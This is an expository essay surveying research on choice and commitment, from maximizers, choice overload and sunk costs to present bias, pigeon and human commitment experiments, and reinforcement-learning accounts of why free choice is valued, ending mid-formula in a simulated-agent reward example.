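Some people may approach every decision this way. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) called them maximizers, as opposed to satisficers, who stop when they find something good enough. A questionnaire sorts people by how much they agree with statements such as "I never settle for second best" and one about flicking through television channels while trying to watch a programme. Maximizers tended to be less happy and more prone to regret and depression.

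Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students from 11 American universities as they looked for their first jobs. Those who scored high on maximizing got starting salaries about 20 percent higher than the others did, but were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search.

These results don't establish that searching for the best job raised students' pay or reduced their enjoyment of the work, because students weren't randomly assigned to be maximizers. Ambitious students may score high on the questionnaire and also apply for better-paid work, which may be less pleasant. The unhappiness could also come before the searching, if generally dissatisfied people keep looking because nothing seems good enough. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but can't remove them. The chocolate experiments did assign people at random, and they suggest that thinking about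 alternatives can lower satisfaction, but the effect of a few minutes' hope on enjoyment of a chocolate is weak evidence about satisfaction with a career.

Sparks, Ehrlinger and Eibach (2012) proposed that maximizers are less satisfied because they avoid commitment. In their studies, maximizers more strongly preferred to be able to revise a choice, and were less likely to come to like what they had chosen. This would fit Gilbert and Ebert's account, since someone who never regards a choice as settled never starts making the best of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, Shiner instead expected maximizers to be more comfortable with reversible decisions than satisficers are, so maximizers might find a final choice less pleasant than a reversible one.

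The questionnaire is part of the problem. Nenkov and colleagues (2008) found that it mixes high standards, a habit of searching through alternatives and difficulty in deciding. A person who finds every decision agonising will score high and will probably also be unhappy, even if she doesn't care about getting the best. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a scale that measures the desire for the best more directly, and found little connection with unhappiness. Cheek and Schwartz (2016) later recommended measuring the goal of getting the best separately from the habit of searching, and leaving out difficulty in deciding. Feeling bad may be linked to endless searching rather than to high standards.

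### Whether long menus put people off

Choice overload is the idea that having many options makes people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they get. In the experiment that made it famous, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a supermarket. About 30 percent of the shoppers who stopped when the table had 6 jams went on to buy one, compared with 3 percent when it had 24.

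Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a longer menu was almost zero, but results varied widely between experiments, and in some, people did better with more options. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation with 99 results from about 7,200 people. They found that long menus caused more trouble when the options were complicated, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they meant to buy something rather than just look, and they did find choice overload after accounting for these conditions.

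The two analyses disagree less than it seems. If long menus help people who know what they want and burden those who don't, we would expect an average effect of zero. But researchers who see scattered results can usually find conditions that appear to explain them, so this explanation is more convincing where an experiment varies the condition directly. Reutskaja and colleagues (2018) looked for a middle ground by scanning the brains of 19 people as they chose among 6, 12 or 24 pictures. Activity in regions associated with reward and effort was highest for 12. That would fit a compromise between variety and the work of comparing, but the sample is far too small to establish the best menu length in general.

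### Waiting for the right moment to invest

None of these experiments can show whether people wait too long, because nobody knows how long a shopper should think before buying a CD player. Economists avoid this problem by setting the odds themselves and calculating the best time to act.

In *Learning to Wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) gave people an investment opportunity whose value V drifted up and down at random on a screen. Investing cost a fixed amount C and could not be undone. The opportunity could also disappear at any moment. The best policy is to invest as soon as V reaches a threshold:

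V* = (1 + w) × C

Here w is the extra return a player should hold out for before investing. If C is 10 and w is 0.5, she should invest when V reaches 15. Investing at 11 would gain her only 1 and give up the chance of more, but if she held out for 25, the opportunity would too often disappear first. Like the value of other open options, w is higher when V swings more widely and when the opportunity is likely to last longer.

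People invested close to the right moment when the best premium was low, but too early when it was higher. They waited longer when conditions called for it, and after many rounds they came close to the best threshold. So they understood that waiting had value, but at first they underestimated how much.

Seale and Rapoport (1997) found that people also tend to stop too soon in the secretary problem. In this problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the very best. With a long list, she should reject roughly the first 37 percent and then take the next candidate who beats all of those. Stopping earlier may still make sense for people who find searching tedious, since the calculation ignores the effort of interviewing.

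### Giving up a failing project

People tend to make the opposite mistake with projects already under way. In *Holding on for Too Long?* (Sandri, Schade and colleagues, 2010), entrepreneurs and other people decided when to close a project with fluctuating returns and collect a fixed sum. Some patience is sensible in this case too, because a closed project can't be reopened. Most participants seemed to understand this, but they held on to a losing project even longer than the calculated optimum. The entrepreneurs did no better than the others.

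The tendency to invest too early but hold on to projects too long fits a habit well known among stock market investors, who cash in gains too soon and put off accepting losses. This explanation fits better than a general fondness for open options, which would make people too slow in both cases, since waiting to invest and carrying on with a project both keep a choice open. Dislike of risk could make an investor take a modest profit early, but it should also make an owner quick to exchange a doubtful project for a certain sum. A preference for doing something, which some players in the door game may have had, would explain early investment but not an owner's failure to act when it is time to give up a project.

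People can find it harder to abandon a project once they have spent money on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could spend its last $1 million of research funds on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor had just started selling a better and cheaper one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 85 percent said they would spend the last million to finish it. When it had spent nothing, 17 percent said they would spend the million on such a plane, though its prospects were just as poor.

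Heath (1995) showed that people can also give up too early, even after spending a lot. In his experiments, people set themselves a budget for a project and stopped when they reached it, although going on would have been profitable. Suppose a woman has spent her whole $100 budget on repairing a bicycle and needs another $10 to finish the job. If the repaired bicycle is worth $80 to her and the broken one nothing, she should pay the $10, but she would stop if she stuck to her budget. The same budget would have limited her losses if the repairs had kept failing.

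## Paying to remove one's own options

If a woman sets a budget for repairing her bicycle, it limits her losses only if she keeps to it when the bicycle is half mended. If she doubts that she will, she can give her bank card to a friend before she starts. She may be willing to pay to remove the option of overspending in this way.

### Why a shorter menu can be better

Robert Strotz gave the classic economic explanation in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A person can make a plan, learn nothing new, and still prefer to break it when the time comes. If she expects this, she has a reason to make the plan hard to break. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, mention one of Strotz's examples, the Christmas clubs of the Great Depression, which made people save through the year for their Christmas shopping.

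Present bias is a simple way to produce such a change of mind. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever is happening right now. Suppose a diner counts everything in the future at half its value. Cake would give her 6 units of pleasure at dinner and cost her 10 units of discomfort the next day, while salad would give her 0 on both days. At dinner, the cake is worth

6 − ½ × 10 = 1

so she orders it. But on the morning before, the pleasure and the discomfort both lie in the future, and the cake is worth

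½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2

In the morning she would therefore give up to 2 units of immediate pleasure to book a table somewhere that doesn't serve cake, but only if she expected to give in. A naive diner, who thinks she will order the salad, sees no reason to make that sacrifice.

Even a diner who will order the salad may want the cake off the menu, if resisting it takes effort. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory on this idea in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Let u(x) be how good an item is in her considered judgment and t(x) how tempting it is. A menu M is then worth

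V(M) = max [u(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where she takes each maximum over the items on the menu. She orders the item with the highest sum of u and t, and pays for the pull of the most tempting item, whether or not she orders it. Suppose the salad has u = 10 and t = 0, while the cake has u = 6 and t = 3:

| Menu | What she orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 10 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 10 − 3 = 7 |
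| Cake | Cake | 9 − 3 = 6 |

She would pay up to 3 to remove a cake she would never have eaten. If the cake's temptation were 6, she would order it, and the mixed menu would be worth no more to her than a menu with only cake.

A diner tempted by cake prefers a menu with only salad to one with both salad and cake. Kreps's theory of flexibility rules out this preference. People who find long menus tiring may also prefer salad alone, but they should prefer cake alone to the mixed menu too. A tempted diner would not, because the mixed menu lets her choose the salad. *Timing and Self-Control* describes related models, in which a patient self plans for the long run and exerts effort to restrain an impulsive one. These models can also explain how mental load changes people's decisions.

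### Pigeons that change their minds

A pigeon's preference between two meals can reverse when the same delay is added to both. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, let six pigeons peck a green key for 2 seconds of access to grain or a white key for 4 seconds of access. The larger meal always came 4 seconds later than the smaller one. They then added an equal delay to both meals, ranging from almost nothing to 12 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute regardless of the bird's choice, so a pigeon could not get more meals by choosing the earlier one.

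All six pigeons preferred the smaller meal when there was almost no added delay, and all of them switched to the larger meal before the added delay reached 8 seconds. When the experimenters removed the added delay, four birds went back to the small meal, but two kept waiting for the large one. The experiment lasted 11 months, so those two may have formed a habit of waiting during the months when it was easier.

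The reversal depends on how value falls with delay. Suppose a pigeon's value for a meal is its length in seconds divided by one plus the delay in seconds, a curve that economists and psychologists call hyperbolic. When the small meal is available at once, it is worth 2, and the large one is worth less:

4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

If the pigeon chooses 10 seconds earlier, the large meal is worth more:

small meal: 2 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.18

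large meal: 4 / (1 + 14) ≈ 0.27

Exponential discounting, in which each second of delay removes the same percentage of the value, could not produce this reversal. Adding 10 seconds to both delays would shrink both values by the same factor, so whichever meal was worth more would still be worth more.

### Pigeons that commit in advance

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) used a similar pair of meals, but let pigeons commit to the larger one in advance. When a pigeon chose directly between 2 seconds of grain at once and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait, it always took the small meal. The pigeons could also choose earlier between two paths, one leading to a key for each meal and the other only to the key for the large, delayed meal. When the paths were short, the pigeons picked the one with both keys and then took the small meal, but when the paths were long, they picked the one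 with a single key and had to wait for the large meal.

One path had always ended in 2 seconds of grain and the other in 4, so a pigeon that compared them far enough in advance would pick the second. These pigeons did not need to foresee their own weakness to do this. The result shows that pigeons will give up an option when losing it gets them more grain, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts.

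In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a separate way to commit to waiting. The pigeons could peck a key for a small meal at once, or leave it alone and get a larger one later. Most of them pecked it on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour that appeared earlier, and pecking it kept the small meal from being offered. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked the early key. They stopped when pecking it no longer prevented the offer, so they had not been pecking it for its colour or out of habit.

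The other seven birds are harder to interpret, because they may not have wanted to commit or may never have learned what the early key did. In his *Annotated Bibliography*, Ainslie stresses that the birds that did learn to use the key did so reliably.

### How a learner could come to commit

Many psychologists model this kind of learning by giving each situation a value and adjusting it with prediction errors. In the standard version, a situation's value is any reward it brings plus a fixed fraction of the next situation's value. This produces exponential discounting, so the learner's preferences don't reverse as a reward gets closer, and it has no reason to commit. Kurth-Nelson and Redish examined four models meant to produce hyperbolic discounting instead, and only one could learn to commit. That model combines many exponential learners with different discount rates and acts on the average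 of their values.

Two learners are enough to show how this works. Suppose an impatient one discounts a meal's value by 80 percent for each second of delay, and a patient one by 10 percent. When the small meal is available at once, both value it at 2. The large meal, 4 seconds away, is worth almost nothing to the impatient learner and about 2.62 to the patient one. The average is about 1.32, so the model chooses the small meal. Ten seconds earlier, the impatient learner gives almost no value to either meal, so the averages depend almost entirely on the patient one. They are then about 0.35 for the small meal and 0.46 for the large one, and the model gives up the small meal in advance.

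None of this requires insight into one's own impulsiveness. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that some psychologists assume such insight is necessary, but that nobody knows how much it matters. Their model also predicts that the most impulsive agents will want commitment most, provided that enough time separates the commitment from the temptation, because patient agents would mostly have waited anyway.

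*Restricting Temptations* (2013) reported a similar result in two laboratory studies of people. With the same rewards and delays throughout, participants chose the larger, later reward more often when they could commit to it than when they had to resist the smaller one by willpower. Participants who gave in more often during the willpower task tended to benefit more from committing. In the study of 58 people, participants also chose the larger reward more often when they could commit to it than when they simply chose between the two rewards. In the study of 20, that difference was not significant.

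### When the birds would have waited anyway

In Rachlin and Green's experiment, pigeons that kept the tempting option took it. Hayes and colleagues (1981), in *Escape from freedom*, made access to the immediate food so brief that their pigeons usually turned it down. One path led to a choice between a red key, which gave food immediately, and a green key, which gave 4 seconds of access to food after a delay. The other path led only to the green key. The experimenters gradually cut access to food from the red key from 2 seconds to a quarter of a second.

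When the immediate meal was long, the birds strongly preferred the free choice and always pecked red. When that meal lasted only a quarter of a second, they began to peck green even when red was available. They now ate much the same food after the same wait on either path, but they strongly preferred the path without the red key.

Goldsmith takes this as evidence that larger rewards outweigh the appeal of choosing. That fits most of the findings about free and forced choice, but it fits this one less well, because by then the birds were getting the larger meal either way. Hayes and colleagues checked that differences in the food obtained could not explain the preference. They randomised the positions of the red and green keys in case the birds preferred one side. They also found that the birds did not avoid red when it appeared on its own, or avoid a path just because it ended in more than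 one key.

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory fits these pigeons fairly well. It predicts that a bird that can resist the red key, but only with some effort, should prefer not to see it. But the experiment doesn't measure effort. A bird might also dislike the free choice because it is briefly torn between red and green, even if waiting is easy. In both cases, the red key makes the free choice worse without changing what the bird eats.

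Commitment can also fail. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a path on which the small, immediate meal was still available but carried a punishment. They chose that path more often when they had to decide further in advance. The commitment usually worked, but occasionally a bird took the small meal anyway and was punished, which left it worse off than if it had never committed.

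### Savings, cigarettes and alcohol

Economists have offered people similar arrangements outside the laboratory. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its only benefit. Of the 710 customers offered the account, 202 opened one. Women were more likely to open one if their answers to earlier questions suggested that they were more impatient about the present than about the future.

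A lock can also protect savings from other people. A woman whose relatives often ask for loans might want to be able to tell them truthfully that she can't withdraw her money. She would open the account even if she trusted herself, so take-up alone doesn't show how many customers were worried about temptation.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a contract under which they paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. Smokers who passed got their money back, and the money of those who failed went to charity. A smoker who was sure of his willpower could gain nothing from the contract that he could not get by quitting on his own.

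Frank Schilbach (2019) ran an experiment with 229 low-income men who drove cycle rickshaws in Chennai, India. Some were paid according to a breath test, 60 rupees if they arrived drunk and 120 if sober. Schilbach also let men choose between these payments and a fixed amount. Over half were willing to give up money for the incentive to stay sober, and some preferred it even to a fixed 150 rupees, more than they could earn by arriving sober every day.

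| Commitment | What people gave up | Take-up | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | Access to their savings | 28% | Savings of everyone offered it grew by 81 percentage points more than in the control group after a year |
| Deposit against smoking | The deposit, if they failed the test | 11% | Everyone offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass after six months |
| Pay that depended on sobriety | Part of a higher fixed payment | Over half | Men assigned the incentives were sober more often by day and saved about 60% more |

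The effect on smoking is small partly because most smokers turned the contract down. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, the smokers who signed became about 27 percentage points more likely to pass:

0.03 / 0.11 ≈ 0.27

The researchers also found an effect in surprise tests after a year, when nobody had a deposit at risk any more.

The 60 percent figure for sobriety compares men whom Schilbach assigned to the incentives with men who received ordinary payments. It shows that the incentives worked, but it doesn't measure how much they helped the men who would have paid for them. Schilbach also found that a lock on savings made less difference to men with incentives to stay sober, presumably because they were already better at leaving their savings alone. This supports the idea that alcohol weakens self-control.

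### Resisting a story

None of these contracts distinguishes people who would have given in from people who would have resisted but found it unpleasant. Séverine Toussaert (2018) separated the two groups in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control through Menu Choices*. Her participants had a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story instead of concentrating. They ranked three menus: no access to the story, access to it, and a choice between the two. A random draw then influenced which menu they got, so some people who had preferred no access still faced the choice.

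Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted diner does. They ranked not having the story available first and having the choice in the middle. When these participants were given the choice, nearly all of them declined the story, as they had expected to.

Someone who ranked three menus at random, without ties, would produce that order one time in six, so careless answers probably account for some of the group but not all. The group's resistance to temptation is better evidence than the ranking. A theory based only on present bias has trouble explaining why people would want to remove an option they correctly expect to turn down. This finding also suggests that a company or government that counts only those who give in will underestimate the burden of temptation, because it will miss people who resist but would rather not have had to.

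### Why so few people pay

People seldom pay much for commitment, although there should be a large market for it if present bias is common. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), David Laibson explains this puzzle partly by the loss of flexibility, which a person who is uncertain about the future may need. Even a modest fee or inconvenience can then deter her from committing.

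The diner shows how quickly this happens. She would pay 2 to avoid a menu with cake. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the evening turns into a celebration, when the cake would give her 16 units of pleasure instead of 6. In the morning, that cake is worth

½ × 16 − ½ × 10 = 3

and she would be sorry to miss it. Booking the table without cake gains her 2 on an ordinary evening and loses her 3 at a celebration:

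0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0

She is as present-biased as before, but she won't pay anything. Low demand for commitment is therefore weak evidence that people have no trouble with temptation, because they may naively expect to behave well without help.

People who are only partly naive are at risk of a worse mistake, which is to sign a contract that is too weak. Suppose the diner thinks she counts the future at half its value but really counts it at 30 percent. She expects the cake to beat the salad by 1 at dinner, so she agrees to a fine of 2 if she eats it. In fact the cake beats the salad by

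6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3

and she eats it and pays the fine. Without the contract, she would have eaten the same cake for nothing.

In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) studied a contract in which savers in the Philippines promised a bank regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. On average, offering the contract increased savings substantially, but 55 percent of those who signed it defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data suggest that many had mistakenly chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. People who seemed more aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign, and less likely to default. A contract can therefore raise average savings even when most of the people who sign it would have been better off without it.

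Later work in Malawi supports the same conclusion. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), Laura Derksen, Jason Kerwin and colleagues offered men at high risk of HIV either a contract that put their own money at stake or an ordinary appointment for a test. Most men who took the contract lost their money. Appointments more than doubled the testing rate, and men who missed them paid no fine. A mild commitment that people can break without penalty may do more good than a strict one, at least when they are poor judges of their own willpower.

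### Contracts to exercise less

The most serious doubt is whether people who accept a commitment want it at all. Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues tested this with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). In one contract, a member gave up a guaranteed $80 for $80 paid only if she visited the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. Accepting could only hurt her unless she wanted the extra push to go. Many members accepted contracts of this kind, and the contracts increased attendance.

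The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if members went to the gym less often. Few people need help to stay away from a gym, yet about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. People who accepted half of the contracts they were offered, without thinking about the terms, would produce the same overlap. So would people who accepted because they thought the researcher wanted them to.

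Whether members accepted a contract also had little to do with how present-biased they were or thought they were. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of this bias, those members became less interested in commitment. If people were signing because they understood their own bias, the information should generally have made them more interested. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left members worse off overall, and that paying them for each visit would have achieved the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

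This makes the take-up figures from other experiments hard to accept at face value, because most of those experiments did not include a contract that nobody should want. Some customers who open a locked savings account may open whatever their bank suggests. Some of the 11 percent of smokers who risked a deposit may have done so out of politeness. Politeness is a less likely explanation for Schilbach's men, because they gave up money, but they could still have been confused about the choice.

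This objection applies less to the pigeons, which had no wish to please Ainslie. His early key that prevented nothing was a control, like the contract to exercise less. A bird that pecked keys indiscriminately would have pecked that one too. But this evidence comes from only three pigeons, and it can't show how common the wish to commit is among people. Toussaert's participants also did more than accept an offer, since they ranked all three menus and then behaved as their rankings implied.

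### Options with a negative value

Even if noise accounts for much of the demand for commitment in people, the rest is enough to rule out one simple account of why they and other animals keep options open. On that account, a menu is worth its best outcome plus a small fixed bonus for each option on it. The bonus would explain why pigeons prefer two rewarded keys to one. But the pigeons in *Escape from freedom* avoided the free choice, even though they ate the same delayed food with or without the red key. A fixed bonus for having that key would have made them prefer the free choice.

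The value of an option must therefore depend on both what it is and how it affects whoever has it. The same person can reasonably pay to keep two job offers open and pay to keep cigarettes out of the house. An experimenter who measures how much she would pay to keep the job offers open learns very little about how she values having cigarettes available, and may even wrongly conclude that she would pay to keep them available.

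## How choosing could come to be valued for itself

A smoker who keeps cigarettes out of the house has probably learned from experience that she smokes whatever is there. Over thousands of meals, she may also have learned that she eats better when she picks the dish herself. If she still wants to pick when every dish is the same, she has come to value choosing for itself. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, and these explanations differ on whether the preference should fade once choosing stops being useful.

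### Symbols that announce a choice

A rat that has often seen a light right before getting food will later press a lever just to switch on the light. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and *On the origin of the reward function* describes it in two steps. The light first gains a stored value because it predicts food. That stored value then itself acts as a reward when the rat later decides what to do. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats still chose such a signal after the food paired with it had lost its value.

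Having a choice could become rewarding in the same way if free choices have usually led to better outcomes than forced ones. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) scanned people's brains while showing them symbols. One kind of symbol meant the participant could choose between two keys that might earn her money, and the other meant she had to accept the key the computer selected. Delgado told the *Ottawa Citizen* that people in his earlier experiments had got excited when they thought rewards depended on what they did.

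Participants liked the choice symbols more. These symbols also produced more activity in the striatum and connected parts of the cortex. The striatum is a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards and select actions.

The brain scans are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the striatum is also active when people prepare to act. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* reports that symbols announcing a choice increased activity in the putamen, which is part of the striatum, and in the cerebellum and supplementary motor area, which help to plan and control movement. Someone about to pick a key has more to prepare than someone told which key to press. The liking ratings are more direct, but participants gave up nothing to make them, and some may have liked the choice symbols because they expected to pick the luckier key.

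In a follow-up by the same two researchers, *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, people again preferred the choice symbols when they could win money, and activity in the lower part of the striatum was higher. But when they could only lose money, they rated the two kinds of symbol about the same on average. A general liking for choice should have appeared in both cases, so people may have learned something narrower, such as that choosing is pleasant when there is something good to choose.

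### Whether a learned liking fades

Conditioned value should fade when the signal stops predicting anything better. Suppose free choice has paid 0.7 on average and forced choice 0.5, so the symbol for free choice is worth 0.2 more to a learner. Then both start to pay 0.5. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, the extra value shrinks by 10 percent with every free choice, on average. After 20 free choices, little of it is left:

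0.2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.02

A learner that mistakenly likes free choice keeps choosing, sees what it gets, and corrects the mistake. A mistaken dislike of forced choice can last much longer, because the learner avoids forced choice and so never finds out that it has improved. This could help explain why some of the people studied by Karsina and colleagues still preferred free choice after it had stopped bringing greater rewards.

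In the experiments by Munuera and colleagues, players preferred free choice from the start of the test, so they probably brought the preference with them. The preference then stayed level when one free picture was clearly better. This is weaker evidence against conditioned value than it seems, because a liking built up over decades might weaken only slightly in one session, and it would recover whenever choosing brought rewards outside the laboratory.

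### Learning more from good surprises

A learner can also overvalue what it chooses if it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice*, propose that people learn this way after free choices. When something turns out better than expected, cells in the midbrain release dopamine, which strengthens connections in the striatum and makes the person more likely to repeat the action. But the dopamine spreads widely, and only the connections that produced the action should change.

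The researchers suggest how the brain could solve this problem (Brown University, 2014). Options that have been rewarding produce stronger signals in the striatum. When the signal for one option is strong enough, a region called the substantia nigra pars reticulata stops blocking the action, and the person acts. This region also stops holding back the dopamine cells, so they respond more strongly to any unexpected reward that follows. An unexpected reward should therefore produce a stronger response just after the striatum has selected an action than when a computer makes the selection.

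The researchers' full model builds on an earlier one by Collins and Frank, which keeps separate records for and against each action. A simpler version with one estimate per option is enough to show how overvaluation arises:

new Q = Q + a × k × (r − Q)

Here Q is the estimated value of the option, r is the reward and a is the learning rate. The factor k is greater than 1 if the person chose freely and the reward was better than expected, and 1 otherwise.

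Suppose a button pays 1 half the time and nothing the other half, with a = 0.1 and k = 3. After a free choice, the learner moves its estimate 30 percent of the way towards a good surprise but only 10 percent of the way towards a bad one. If the estimate starts at 0.5, a win raises it to 0.65, and a loss after that lowers it only to 0.585. On average, it keeps rising until the effects of wins and losses balance:

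½ × 0.3 × (1 − Q) = ½ × 0.1 × Q, so Q = 0.75

When the computer selects the same button, the estimate averages 0.5, which is correct. The learner would therefore pay up to 0.25 a trial to choose for itself. Paying would not correct its overestimate of what it earns by choosing, because a fee lowers wins and losses by the same amount. With a fee of 0.2, it would earn 0.3 a trial on average but estimate its earnings at 0.55, so it would turn down a forced choice worth 0.5.

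### Testing the model

Cockburn and colleagues tested their idea with 80 people, who learned how often various Japanese characters won or lost them a point. The chance of winning ranged from 20 to 80 percent. On some trials they chose between two characters, and on others they had to take the one the computer marked. The forced trials were a yoked control with different characters, so for each character a person had chosen, there was an equally rewarding one they had been made to take.

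Afterwards, people tended to prefer the character they had chosen to its twin if it won more often than it lost, but they showed no such preference for characters that mostly lost. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, point out that the design avoids a weakness of simpler experiments. People who pick one of two equally good items often rate it higher afterwards, but that may be because having to choose made them work out which one they liked better.

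The simple rule gives different overestimates for different chances of reward:

| Chance that the button pays 1 | Average estimate after forced choices | Average estimate after free choices | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

It predicts a large bias even for a button that gives a reward only a quarter of the time, which does not fit the results for characters that mostly lost. The full model predicted those results, presumably because a poor option seldom produces a signal strong enough to trigger the larger dopamine response. People also pick poor options less often, so they get fewer good surprises from them.

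The asymmetry may come from attention rather than dopamine. Niv and colleagues note that people are probably more attentive when they have to choose well to earn a reward than when they follow instructions, and closer attention could also strengthen learning. They think it less likely that the asymmetry comes from random fluctuations in how a person values an option. She would tend to choose the option when it seemed unusually good, which could exaggerate what she learned from a reward. This should produce the strongest bias for options that started with a low value, but the experiment found the bias only for good ones.

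The researchers also tested saliva for variants of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine. In people with one variant, the bias towards freely chosen characters was strongest for those that won 80 percent of the time, while in the others it was strongest for those that won 60 percent. Changing the balance between learning from good and bad results in the model could reproduce this difference.

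This result connects the bias to learning in the striatum but doesn't show that free choice amplifies dopamine signals. Niv and colleagues think the two genetic groups probably did not differ in the amplification itself. The sample is also small for a genetic study, and links between single genes and behaviour have often failed to replicate.

### Free and imposed choices

Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in four experiments with about 100 people, according to ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). People gained or lost money after choices they had made freely or the experimenters had imposed. They gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after free choices, but equal weight to both after imposed ones.

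*Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* reports higher learning rates for free choices than for instructed ones, but faster learning alone would not produce a preference for choosing. If the learning rate for the button rose from 0.1 to 0.3 for good and bad surprises alike, the estimate of its value would fluctuate more but still average 0.5. That preference would arise only if the rate were higher for good surprises than for bad ones.

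A reviewer of *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* calls the difference between learning from good and bad surprises robust and replicable. But researchers infer how much people learn from each kind of surprise from what they choose next, and someone who repeats a choice after a loss may be ignoring the loss or just following a habit. Comparing free with imposed choices doesn't remove this problem if people form habits mainly around actions they chose themselves.

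Chambon and colleagues also simulated learners with this bias and found that it improved their performance on the same tasks. Under the simple rule, if one button pays 10 percent of the time and another 30 percent, the biased estimates average 0.25 and about 0.56. The bias widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.31, which can make the better button easier to pick out. With buttons that pay 70 and 90 percent of the time, it shrinks the gap from 0.2 to about 0.09. The bias could therefore help a learner when rewards are rare and hurt it when they are common, so success on a few laboratory tasks is weak evidence that the bias suits natural environments.

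### From liking what one chose to liking choice

In Cockburn's experiment, people preferred particular characters they had chosen, but they were not asked whether they wanted to choose again. This bias could still create a taste for choice if a symbol that leads to free choice takes on the inflated value of the options that follow it. Free choice would then gain conditioned value from rewards that seem better than they are.

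This explanation fits Munuera and colleagues' results poorly. When a picture always pays, a player who knows this can't be pleasantly surprised by it, so the overestimate should be zero. Yet players picked free choice just as often when rewards were certain as when pictures paid half the time. Their estimates of how often pictures paid were also about equally accurate for free and forced choices. The values that guide people's choices may differ from the odds they report, but that would not explain why players preferred free choice when rewards were certain.

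A learner also overvalues a free choice when it judges the choice by an option that has merely been lucky, even if its learning rates do not differ. Suppose two buttons each pay half the time and the learner has tried each four times. On average, the one with the better record will appear to pay about 64 percent of the time. This bias shrinks as the learner gets more experience with both buttons.

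The overestimate from unequal learning rates does not shrink with experience. It should last as long as free choices keep producing surprising results, even if forced choices are just as good. It would disappear if the free button always or never gave a reward, because the results would no longer be surprising. If the button stopped giving rewards, four losses in a row would lower the learner's estimate from 0.75 to 0.49, just below the value of a forced choice that was still rewarded half the time. To tell this bias from an ordinary learned liking, an experimenter would therefore need to test both what happens when free choices are no better than forced ones and what happens when free choices are no longer rewarded.

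### Rewards that are there from birth

A young animal can't know where it will find food, but it can inherit a liking for exploring. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used computer simulations to find out which inherited likings would help a learner most. They defined fitness as the number of meals an agent ate in its life. The agent learned from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, rather than directly from fitness. The researchers searched for the reward function that led to the most meals.

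In one simulation, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but once the agent opened it, it had to eat in the next step or the food escaped. The box then stayed open for ten steps on average before closing with new food inside. The boxes' corners varied from one simulated world to another, so an agent could not inherit the way to them and had to learn it.

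The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. When food was available throughout life, the best one gave a reward of 0.7 or 0.3 for eating, depending on whether the other box was also open. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, and a small penalty for being hungry at other times. Although opening a box did not itself feed them, agents with this reward function ate more than agents rewarded only for eating. They ran back and forth between the boxes, which usually took less time than waiting for one to close.

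In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the best reward function kept opening them anyway, and already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. This directly tests fading, at least in simulated agents. A learned liking for opening boxes would have died out during the period without food, but the inherited reward did not depend on food, so the behaviour continued.

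### Why limited agents need extra rewards

Singh and colleagues' other world had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when it stood on the same square. It also planned as if its current surroundings were all that mattered, so it ignored which corridors it had already checked.

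The researchers tried adding a reward for doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place. If c is the number of steps since it last did so, the total reward was

reward = b₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c)

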